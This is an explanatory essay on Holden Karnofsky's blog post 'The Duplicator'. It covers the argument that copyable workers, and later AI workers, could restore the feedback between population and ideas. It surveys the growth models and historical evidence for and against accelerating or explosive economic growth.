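# Holden Karnofsky's "The Duplicator" and the argument that AI would restore the feedback between population and ideas

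## What "The Duplicator" argues

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the blog post *The Duplicator* on 20 July 2021. It is about an imaginary machine that copies people, taken from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, where a boy walks into the machine and two identical boys walk out. Karnofsky argues that this machine, with no other new technology, would make the world economy grow faster than it ever has. The copied people would have ideas, the ideas would raise output, and the output would pay for more copies.

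"The Duplicator" is the second post in "The Most Important Century", a series on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes which argues that this century could matter more for humanity than any other. The previous post argues that our civilisation, or something descended from it, has a reasonable chance of eventually spreading through the galaxy, although Karnofsky thinks it more than 50% likely that this never happens. Karnofsky's roadmap to the series describes "The Duplicator" as the mechanism by which "eventually" could become "soon". Later posts replace the machine with two possible technologies, digital people and advanced AI. Digital people are detailed computer simulations of particular persons, and *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* applies the same growth argument to them. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anyone really foresaw a Duplicator or whether the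 actual concern was digital people and AI, Karnofsky said it was the latter.

### The machine and the people worth copying

Karnofsky assumes that each copy appears at once as an adult, in the original's current mental state or an earlier one (his example is himself as of 1 January 2015). He also assumes that copies function normally and that people can make any number of them, each at a noticeable cost. The cost matters to the argument because it ties the number of copies to what the economy can afford. If copies were free, the population could jump to any size on the first day, regardless of output.

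Speed matters just as much, because an ordinary clone starts life as a baby and takes years to become useful. One commenter on the forum asked whether the practical lesson was to clone the mathematician John von Neumann, and another asked whether altruists should have more children. Karnofsky replied that the post pointed to no particular conclusion about biological cloning or having more children, since their consequences are less extreme.

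"The Duplicator" makes two claims about copying that are easy to confuse. The first concerns people whose time is scarce. Karnofsky observes that much of the economy is organised around a few people who face far more demands on their time than they can meet. Copies of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, could work at every level of the company and make decisions as he would. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could follow up the experiments that the original has no time for, and could also take up physics or computer science. The Doudna example is more convincing. Pichai's time is scarce partly because he is chief executive, and Google would still have only one chief executive if he were copied.

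The other claim is that copying would change how the whole economy grows. This would hold even if everyone copied were ordinary, as long as ordinary people sometimes have useful ideas. The larger argument of the series depends on this claim.

### Why numbers matter for growth

Economists usually explain an economy's output by three things: labour (people working), capital (machines, energy and nearly everything else that work requires) and productivity (how much a given amount of labour and capital produces). Productivity depends largely on ideas, including inventions, designs and better methods.

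Ideas, unlike labour and capital, are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives the example that equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. A larger population finds more ideas, and everyone benefits from them.

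Karnofsky illustrates this with food. Two people live on two units of food, one unit each. Each has an idea that doubles production, so output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units. That feeds eight people, who have eight ideas. Karnofsky makes these ideas weaker, each raising output by half instead of doubling it, on the assumption that people find the best ideas first. Output still reaches 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, enough for 205 people, who have 205 more ideas.

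The first round multiplies output by 4 and the second by more than 25, although each idea in the second round is worth less. All of this acceleration comes from sharing ideas. If each idea improved only its inventor's own plot, the first round would give 4 units and the second 6, and having more people would not speed up the improvement of any one plot. With sharing, a third round would outdo the second as long as each of its 205 ideas added more than about 1.6%. Karnofsky says in a footnote that, in general, more people bring faster progress only if their number grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next idea.

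In this example, more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This is the ideas feedback loop, and it changes growth from exponential to accelerating. In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same. Income per person in the United States, for example, has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years. In accelerating growth, the rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, growth is hyperbolic. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next 16, the next 8, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years, and the formula gives infinite output at a definite date.

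Most of the loop is standard economics. In Jones's model, people produce ideas and ideas raise income, but the population growth rate is set outside the model. Steady population growth then yields steady income growth. Karnofsky points out that the usual models leave out the step from more output to more people, and that adding it makes growth accelerate under plausible assumptions. Some recent models complete the loop differently. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), higher output pays for further research.

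### How the loop broke

On Karnofsky's account, more output led to more people for most of history, because more food meant more surviving children. He cites work by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, in which models of this type fit estimates of world output over thousands of years reasonably well. He notes that other researchers dispute the fit.

After the demographic transition, which was under way in rich countries by about 1880, richer people had fewer children. Extra output now raised living standards instead of increasing the population. In Karnofsky's illustration of this stage, the harvest is enormous, the population stays the same, and people juggle the surplus corn.

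| Period | What extra output leads to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demographic transition | More people, so more ideas | Accelerating |
| Since the demographic transition | Richer people | Constant percentage rate |
| With the Duplicator | More people, so more ideas | Accelerating again |

The dates fit less neatly than they appear to in the table. Karnofsky writes that growth has been constant for "the last few hundred years", which would mean that acceleration ended well before births fell. Jones's 150 years of steady American growth fits better.

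The reason births fell also affects whether a machine could undo the change. According to the post, people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer. Galor (2011), in *The Demographic Transition*, argues that the cause was not wealth but faster technical progress, which raised the demand for educated workers and led parents to put their resources into schooling a few children well. Fertility began to fall across Western Europe in the same decade, the 1870s, in countries with very different incomes. In 1870, output per person in 1990 prices was $3,190 in England and $1,840 in Germany, while Finland's was about a third of England's. Galor also cites evidence from many countries between 1870 and 2000 that higher income per worker went with more births, after controlling for education and mortality.

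If Galor is right, the Duplicator is well suited to the problem. Karnofsky stresses that children take a lot of time and energy to raise and are slow to mature. Galor's account adds the cost of making them skilled, which the Duplicator also removes, because a copied engineer is already trained. But people would still have to spend income on copies rather than comfort, and the post assumes that enough of them would.

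The middle row of the table raises the question of how growth has continued with the loop broken. Karnofsky takes the answer from Jones in a later post, *One Cold Link*. Population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in American incomes in recent decades. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people doing research and a better match of talent to jobs. None of these can rise forever, since no country can educate more than its whole population. In Jones's framework, growth eventually becomes very slow unless something replaces population growth as a source of researchers. Karnofsky describes these as implications of the leading simple models, not settled science.

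Karnofsky does not present the argument as new. The reading list in "The Duplicator" begins with "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, as an accessible statement of the view that population growth is the bottleneck. Alexander placed the break in 1960, some eighty years after births began to fall in Western Europe. In 1960, world population was still growing at close to its fastest rate ever.

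### The worked example

The post's footnotes include a small numerical model. A hundred people produce 100 units of resources, one each. Every 10 units allow them to make one more duplicate. They also have five new ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. In year 2, 110 people therefore produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units in all.

For the years after that, Karnofsky mentions only "another 5% productivity growth", and the example could continue in two ways. Productivity could rise by 5% every year regardless of population. Or the number of ideas could grow in proportion to the number of people, as the argument requires, so that 110 people have 5.5 ideas and raise productivity by 5.5%, and the rate keeps rising with population. The results are close at first and then diverge.

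| Year | Output if productivity always rises 5% | Output if new ideas are proportional to headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 183 | 189 |
| 10 | 439 | 607 |
| 15 | 1,235 | 6,429 |

Growth speeds up even in the middle column, from 15.5% in the first step to 20.5% by year 10, because people become more productive and can each afford more copies. But the copies contribute only their labour. Productivity would rise by the same 5% with ten people or ten million, so the feedback loop lacks the step from more people to more ideas.

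Only the right-hand column closes the feedback loop. By year 10 the two populations are still similar, at 283 and 302 people, and the columns differ mostly in output per person, at 1.55 and 2.01 units. Output in the right-hand column is by then growing at 33% a year, and in year 26 it passes the largest number an ordinary spreadsheet can hold, about 10³⁰⁸. With the fixed 5%, output takes more than two centuries to reach that limit. This is why Karnofsky's own table ends in a run of spreadsheet errors, while a comparison in which population simply grows exponentially runs for around 1,000 years without errors.

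The model is optimistic in two ways. Each idea is worth 1% however many came before it, whereas in the food example ideas lose value from one round to the next. And if a copy takes 10 units to make, the hundred people use everything they produce on copying and have nothing left to live on. The second problem is easy to fix, because the figures come out the same if a copy takes one unit and people set aside a tenth of their output for copying. The first is more serious, because whether the acceleration lasts depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

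### How fast, and how sure

World output has doubled every few decades over the past century. Karnofsky writes that with a Duplicator, it could double every year or every month. Doubling every year is 100% annual growth, and doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. Tom Davidson, whose report for Open Philanthropy Karnofsky cites for the economic theory, defines explosive growth as gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) rising by more than 30% annually. Both of Karnofsky's rates are far above that threshold.

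Karnofsky argues loosely for the yearly or monthly doubling, without calculating it from the cost of a copy or the value of an idea. If the machine restored the kind of acceleration in Roodman's model of history, output would become infinite some time in the next century. Karnofsky immediately says this is impossible, because the galaxy has finite atoms and energy. But an economy that keeps accelerating towards such a limit must pass through very high growth rates on the way. How high depends on what stops the acceleration. Karnofsky names only very distant limits, but a shortage of land or laboratories, for example, could stop it much sooner.

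The forecast also leaves open whether any of this would be good. Karnofsky suggests that copying on such a scale might end material need, or might set off a race in which people make as many copies of themselves as they can to try to take over the population.

In a note in the collected edition of the Cold Takes series *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky says that if past growth turned out not to have accelerated in this way, the overall argument would be somewhat weaker but the theoretical case would be unaffected.

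## Did more people once mean faster growth?

The main historical evidence for the ideas feedback loop is the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer set out a model in which a larger population grows faster, and compared it with estimates of world population over the past million years. Growth theorists already had models in which more people meant more inventions, but they usually dismissed this implication as contrary to the facts. China and India, for example, had huge populations and were poor. Kremer answered that inventions cross borders. Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, so its growth depends little on its own population. A fair test therefore has to use the whole world, or regions that had no contact with one another.

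### Kremer's model

Kremer assumes a farming economy with a fixed amount of land. Output is Y = A × L^α, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of people and α is below 1 because each person produces less as more people share the same land. If α is two thirds, doubling the population raises output by only 59%.

Income per person is then A / L^(1−α). Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that this income always returns to subsistence. When technology improves, income rises and population grows, until crowding brings income back to its old level. Technology therefore determines the size of the population, and L^(1−α) rises in proportion to A. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

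The last assumption is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Since everyone can use each invention, the growth rate of technology is g × L, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is

g × L / (1−α).

Twice as many people means that population grows twice as fast. This is hyperbolic growth.

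Real populations cannot keep up with such a formula, because people can have only so many children. In a fuller version of the model, technology eventually improves too fast for births to keep up, and income per person rises. Kremer assumes that population growth falls at high incomes, so the model produces a demographic transition by itself. A machine that copied adults would remove the limit that births place on the speed of population growth. The long period before incomes rose is therefore the most relevant to Karnofsky's argument.

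### How much harder ideas can get

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. Kremer also tried a more general research equation, which Jones had proposed:

yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^φ

δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra people help. If λ is 1, twice as many people do twice as much research, and if it is below 1, some of their work overlaps. The exponent φ determines how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last, so ideas get harder to find.

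Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ). Since A is proportional to L^(1−α) while income stays at subsistence, population growth is proportional to L raised to the power λ − (1−α)(1−φ). Growth accelerates if this power is positive, which means that

λ > (1−α)(1−φ).

The condition means that extra researchers have to outweigh the extra difficulty of the ideas a larger population needs to feed itself. Whether they do depends on φ and on 1−α, land's share of output. Kremer's "generous" estimate of the land share is one third, because landlords usually took less than half the crop and people in even very poor economies did some work besides farming. Kremer also considers a land share of 0.1, in a version where capital grows with output. In that version, the land share replaces 1−α in the condition.

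An estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, based on aggregate American data, corresponds to φ = −2.1, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, so 1−φ is 3.1. Suppose that λ is 1 and the population doubles. With a land share of one third, technology must first improve by 26% to feed everyone, after which each further 1% improvement takes 2.05 times as much research as before. The number of researchers has only doubled, so growth slows by about 2%. With a land share of 0.1, technology needs to improve by only 7%, each further 1% takes 1.24 times as much research, and growth speeds up by about 60%.

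The table gives the power of population to which population growth is proportional, with λ at 1. Zero would mean ordinary exponential growth.

| How hard ideas get to find | Land share 0.1 | Land share one third |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 (Kremer's simple model) | 1 | 1 |
| φ = 0 (each idea adds a fixed amount to A) | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| φ = −2.1 (from Bloom and co-authors) | 0.69 | −0.03 |

The narrow failure in the last cell does not refute Kremer, because that cell combines a land share for farming societies with a value of φ for the United States between 1930 and 2015, and ideas may have been easier to find in the Bronze Age. But the failure means that the theory alone cannot establish that growth accelerated in the past. Kremer's estimates, λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, are of little help because they assume that population growth was proportional to population.

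Kremer also considered whether technological progress could have sped up by itself, regardless of population size. This would require λ = 0 and φ of about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so with φ at 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing close to that happened.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer divided the time from 1 million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population's growth rate in each with its size at the start. Each additional billion people was associated with an increase of 0.524 percentage points in annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

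The close fit comes largely from the modern era. Kremer's table gives a population of five million in 5000 BC. For the period starting then, the estimated slope implies growth of about 0.003% a year, but the table shows 0.034%, about thirteen times as much. This error of only 0.03 percentage points has little effect on the regression, which also has to fit growth of 2% in the 1960s. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope barely changed but the R² fell to 0.62.

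The other test compares separate regions, so it does not need a long series of population figures. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If these regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
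|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

When Europeans restored contact around 1500, the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and ways of making fire. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the probability of this order arising by chance was 1 in 24. The people of Flinders Island, which is near Tasmania and much smaller, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Including them lowers the probability to 1 in 120.

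This is better evidence for a causal effect of population than the regression, because a worldwide trend over time cannot explain differences between regions. But there are only four or five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The effect sizes don't match either. The model reproduces the density of the Old World in 1500 only if population raises growth about six times as strongly as in the regression, and even then its prediction for the Americas is about a sixth of the density given by Kremer's sources.

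In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2023, revised 2024), Eden and Kuruc compared the benefit of extra inventors with the drawback of sharing limited resources. They found that in the long run a larger population goes with higher income per person. Their result supports Kremer's mechanism only indirectly, because they chose realistic values for a model and did not test it against history.

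### Extending the curve to infinity

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates. They projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) applied a more careful version of the method to gross world product (GWP). The GWP estimates run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, assuming four million people at a subsistence income of $400, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. In the model, the growth rate depends on GWP raised to a power B, with a small constant adjustment and random shocks. Growth is exponential on average if B is zero and accelerates if B is positive. Without the shocks, GWP in the model reaches infinity even when B is positive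 but well below Kremer's value of about 1. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by nearly half.

The shocks matter because their effects accumulate. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which affects its later growth. Roodman ran the fitted model many times from 10,000 BC. In one simulation, growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual gross world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

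When Roodman's model starts from gross world product (GWP) in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060, and fitting the model to population instead of GWP moved it to 2175.

Roodman also compared each observation with a forecast made only from earlier data. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while all four observations since 1990 were low relative to theirs. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates the slow, steady growth of recent decades, which are the periods with the best data.

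The year 2047 comes from extending the historical relation between the size of the economy and its growth forward from 2019, assuming no new machine, so it doesn't predict when a Duplicator would take effect. A Duplicator's effects would depend on when somebody built it, what a copy cost and how many useful ideas the copies had, and the model includes none of these.

Roodman does not read the date literally either. Real innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinity but not enormous growth. When he simulated an economy that used up its natural resources, growth exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could speed up or break down.

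### The dispute over the early data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, found little evidence that growth was hyperbolic before modern times. The most basic problem is the quality of the data. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

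In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of Kremer's 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of this size is quite possible, since Roodman uses an uncertainty range of 75% either way for that date.

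Garfinkel also argued that Kremer's regression cannot distinguish gradual acceleration from a single jump. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2%, the regression would still show that larger populations grew faster. Garfinkel therefore fitted the relation using only data from before 1700. The exponent on population came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range is compatible with both exponential growth and substantial acceleration, so the early data do not strongly support either one.

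Garfinkel leaned towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in how economies grow. Most prominent economic historians hold some version of this view. The revolution began in Britain, although China had about thirty times as many people and similarly advanced technology. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, through food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much work each person could do. Fossil fuels removed that limit. Garfinkel's remaining objection is that, with estimates of φ from recent data, Kremer's model may not predict accelerating growth at all, as in the last cell of the table above.

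Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use. But he argued that discarding them leaves people with the views they held before, and that a noisy curve that keeps accelerating is a simpler hypothesis than a series of separate eras, each with its own growth rate. The curve also fits better after 1500, when the data improve and growth plainly accelerates over several centuries. As for Britain and China, he regarded a gap of a few hundred years as ordinary noise in a process that took ten thousand years.

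Garfinkel was not persuaded that the growth after 1500 showed that more people meant faster growth, because a transition between two eras would also take a few centuries. Part of the growth also came from American crops such as maize and potatoes, which Europeans and Asians could plant on poor land. Garfinkel cited historians who find few signs that China was approaching an industrial revolution. Roodman agreed that acceleration may have come in episodes, but objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether the growth rate was strictly proportional to size, when growth accelerates if its rate rises with any positive power of size.

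Later studies mostly find that population growth changed in steps. *Verhulst Equation and the Universal Pattern for the Global Population Growth* (2024) finds that the growth rate rose 4.6-fold around 4700 BC. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds more than 11,000 years of slower growth, then a switch in about 1693 to a hyperbolic path that would reach infinity in 2030. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds hyperbolic growth from about 1680 to 1966 and a falling growth rate afterward.

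These results count against Kremer's claim that one relation held from prehistory onwards, but they are compatible with acceleration between 1700 and the 1960s. Both Kremer's mechanism and a gradual industrial transition would produce that acceleration. Because these studies, too, depend on estimates for the early centuries, they cannot resolve Garfinkel's complaint about the data.

### If growth came in steps

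Karnofsky responded to the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess was that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that even if they did not, a good replacement forecast would still give a fair chance of explosive growth this century.

The replacement comes from economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes history as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In the 2000 revision, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial era was heading for a doubling every 6.3 years. This model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but it also had more adjustable numbers.

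Hanson assumed that the next era would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. The economy grew roughly 250 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and roughly 140 times as fast again in the industrial era. Another change on that scale would cut the economy's doubling time to about two weeks, and Hanson thought it could come within a century.

Two or three past jumps are weak evidence for another, and Karnofsky concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the eras to follow a pattern. Hanson's account of the present has not held up well either. In his account, a growth mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years becomes dominant in about 2020, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019 and has not come close to the 6.3-year pace since.

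Karnofsky needs the history only to answer people who think that explosive growth would break with all experience and so requires exceptional proof. Growth has sped up enormously at least once, which answers that objection whether it happened smoothly or in jumps. Christiano's best guess was that growth would eventually speed up again, but he thought the historical record supported only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether this would happen soon.

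"The Duplicator" makes the more specific claim that having more people would cause the acceleration. Hanson's eras support this claim less than Kremer's model does, because growth could have jumped as a result of farming and fossil fuels, whatever the size of the population. Hanson does suggest that a larger economy may have more chances to discover the next mode of growth. In that case, copying people would bring the next jump sooner, but growth between jumps would remain exponential.

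## How AI workers could take the place of copied people

Nobody knows how to build a machine that copies people, so the argument depends on another kind of worker whose numbers can grow with output. Karnofsky's first candidate, in the post after "The Duplicator" on Cold Takes, is digital people. A digital person is software, so anyone with enough computers could copy one instantly. Digital people could also run faster than humans, perhaps by thousands or millions of times, or more slowly to save money. One of them could make hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, then keep the most successful copy and make more of it.

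Karnofsky argues that digital people could set off rapid growth even though they would have no bodies and much work is physical. They would not have to do every job, such as hairdressing, but only the work that produces more computers: mining the metal, designing and making the chips, and supplying the energy. He thinks they could do all of this with the help of robots.

Later posts in the series turn from simulated people to AI. The kind of AI that matters is one that can do essentially everything humans do to advance science and technology, which Karnofsky calls PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". With PASTA, more AI workers would produce more ideas. For more output to lead to more workers, it must also be possible to spend that output on the computing power to run more AI.

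### Labour that output can buy

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the economic version of the argument. Suppose Google announced robots that could do any task a human worker can do, for less money. Total labour would then be human labour plus AI labour, and firms could spend part of their output on more robots. As before the demographic transition, labour would be an accumulable input, meaning that its stock grows when output grows.

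In the notation of Kremer's model, the new link is

yearly gain in L = s × Y.

Here s is the number of AI workers the economy adds per unit of output. It equals the share of output spent on adding them divided by the price of one AI worker.

Since Y = A × L^α, the workforce grows at the rate s × A / L^(1−α), which is s times output per worker. Output per worker stays level only if technology rises in proportion to L^(1−α), as it did for Kremer's farmers at subsistence. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore the same as before, λ > (1−α)(1−φ). When it holds, technology raises output per worker faster than crowding lowers it, so the workforce grows at a rising rate.

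The condition is easier to meet today than in a farming economy. Output can buy machines as well as AI workers, so 1−α shrinks to the share of inputs that nobody can make more of, chiefly land and other natural resources. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that share below 5%, compared with Kremer's one third for early farming. With λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, the value from Bloom and co-authors, the difference between the two sides of the condition rises from −0.03 to about 0.85. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates from the same evidence that growth accelerates as long as the combined share of inputs that output can buy is above 0.68.

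### What a copy costs

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed of growth depends on the price of an AI worker compared with what the worker produces in a year. Suppose that each AI worker produces $100,000 a year and that a fifth of all output is spent on more of them. Suppose also that technology doesn't change, nothing wears out, and extra workers are as productive as the first.

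| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 2% | 35 years |
| $100,000 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| $67,000 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| $20,000 | 100% | 1 year |

These figures do not depend on past growth rates. On these assumptions, an AI worker would have to cost $20,000 for the economy to double every year, as Karnofsky estimates it could. Doubling every month would require a price of about $1,700. If a fifth of the AI workers wore out and needed replacing each year, growth in the second row would fall to zero.

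Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from 2023 chip prices that an AI worker would actually cost $15,000. They assumed that AI software would be as efficient as the human brain, which they took to perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At that price, output in their model grows by 30% a year if the economy invests about 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which is also possible, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

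The $15,000 figure is too low for this purpose because it covers only one year of work. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, a chip costs $60,000 over three years, including electricity, and does the work of 1.6 brains. Adding a worker for three years therefore costs about $37,500, and the economy would have to invest about 38% of output. Falling prices could close this gap fairly soon, since they expect the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. They leave out the cost of robot bodies, which AI workers would need for physical work.

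The calculation includes no new ideas, so cheap enough AI workers could produce explosive growth without the ideas feedback loop. That growth would be very fast but would not accelerate. The dispute over Kremer's early population figures does not affect this version of the argument.

An important difference between AI workers and copied people is that copied people eat, need homes and buy things, so an economy with twice as many people can make twice as much of everything. If GWP leaves out whatever AI systems consume, all the extra output has to go to the existing humans. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make explosive growth harder without better products. But they argue that output could grow many times over before better products become necessary, because existing technology would be enough to bring everyone up to the living standards of the richest.

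The Duplicator also depended on people paying for copies rather than for their own comfort. Investors would buy AI workers for profit, and the return would rise as the workers became more productive. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future income, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

### Why did acceleration stop?

Davidson assumes that the demographic transition ended the acceleration of growth. A rival explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. If so, growth might not accelerate even if AI workers restored the feedback between population and ideas.

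Davidson thinks the demographic transition is the better explanation, because growth models suggest that it would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find. In the research equation, technology cannot keep accelerating with any φ below 1 if the number of researchers does not respond to output. Davidson also argues that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, despite the difficulty of finding new ideas. With natural resources at 5% of output and λ at 1, φ would have to be below −19 to prevent this acceleration, and the estimate is −2.1.

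This reasoning assumes that the research equation is correct. Some growth theorists think growth stayed steady over the past century, even as the number of researchers rose greatly, because extra researchers added almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek point out that the evidence from Bloom and co-authors cannot rule this out, because it gives only the ratio of λ to 1−φ. The same ratio could mean that extra researchers help a lot and ideas get much harder to find, or that both effects are tiny. If both are tiny, millions of AI researchers would speed up technology only slightly. Davidson gave a probability of about 75% to the view that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in incomes.

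### Automating production and automating research

Davidson considers robots that can do every job, while Trammell and Korinek ask what happens if AI takes over only the production of goods and services, or only research.

If machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines, output grows quickly even if technology stands still. If technology also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising. For example, the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Even so, output never becomes infinite at a finite date.

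Scarce natural resources would weaken the effect. If those resources earn 5% of income, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technological progress, so technology that improves by 1% a year would make output grow by 20% a year. The multiple is 1.5 in an economy where human labour is the scarce input and machines earn a third of income.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because people still have to produce goods. More AI researchers improve technology, but growth accelerates without limit only if λ is greater than 1−φ. The estimate from Bloom and co-authors implies that λ is only about a third of 1−φ. On that estimate, automating research would raise technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

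Growth could still be much faster for a while. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. These AI researchers might also invent the machines that automate production, and the research-only stage would then be short.

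The average also hides large differences between fields. For computer chips, the ratio of λ to 1−φ is about 5, and for software it appears to be above 1. Research in these fields directly increases the number or ability of AI researchers, so it could be self-reinforcing even if research in the wider economy is not. But a lack of profit might slow it, because a company earns money from an invention only until a better one replaces it. If inventions came very fast, few would repay their cost.

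### The 2026 model

A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues combines these cases and allows for AI doing only some of the work. It contains two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips provide more and better AI researchers, who improve software, chips and other technology. In the economic loop, which is the closest equivalent of the Duplicator, higher output pays for more research and computing power.

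Growth accelerates without limit if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express this condition in money terms, as a requirement that each dollar spent on running AI eventually bring in more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's current share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks that AI can do.

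By the paper's estimates, AI would need to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector to reach the threshold. At 8%, the steady growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas has slowed chip research much less. In the paper's simulation, if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

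These results depend heavily on the model's Cobb-Douglas formula for combining tasks, in which doubling the work done on a given share of tasks always raises output by the same percentage. If AI does 5% of tasks, each doubling of AI workers raises output by about 3.5%. Having a million times as many AI workers would double output, even if people did the other 95% of the work exactly as before. The formula also implies that machines' share of income rises in line with the share of tasks they take over. Machines have taken over many tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but labour's share of income has stayed fairly steady, so either the formula is wrong or people found new tasks about as fast as they lost old ones.

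Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that tasks still done by humans could hold growth back, but they find that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth. The six-year result therefore comes mostly from assuming that AI already does all software research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the acceleration condition, including the economic loop, as one of the problems economists have yet to solve.

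Forethought, where Davidson works, has published rough odds that separate parts of the process could keep AI progress accelerating. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds at about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips, which has the highest odds, is also the part that most resembles copying workers. These odds are not independent support for the 2026 model, because they draw on mathematical work by two of its authors.

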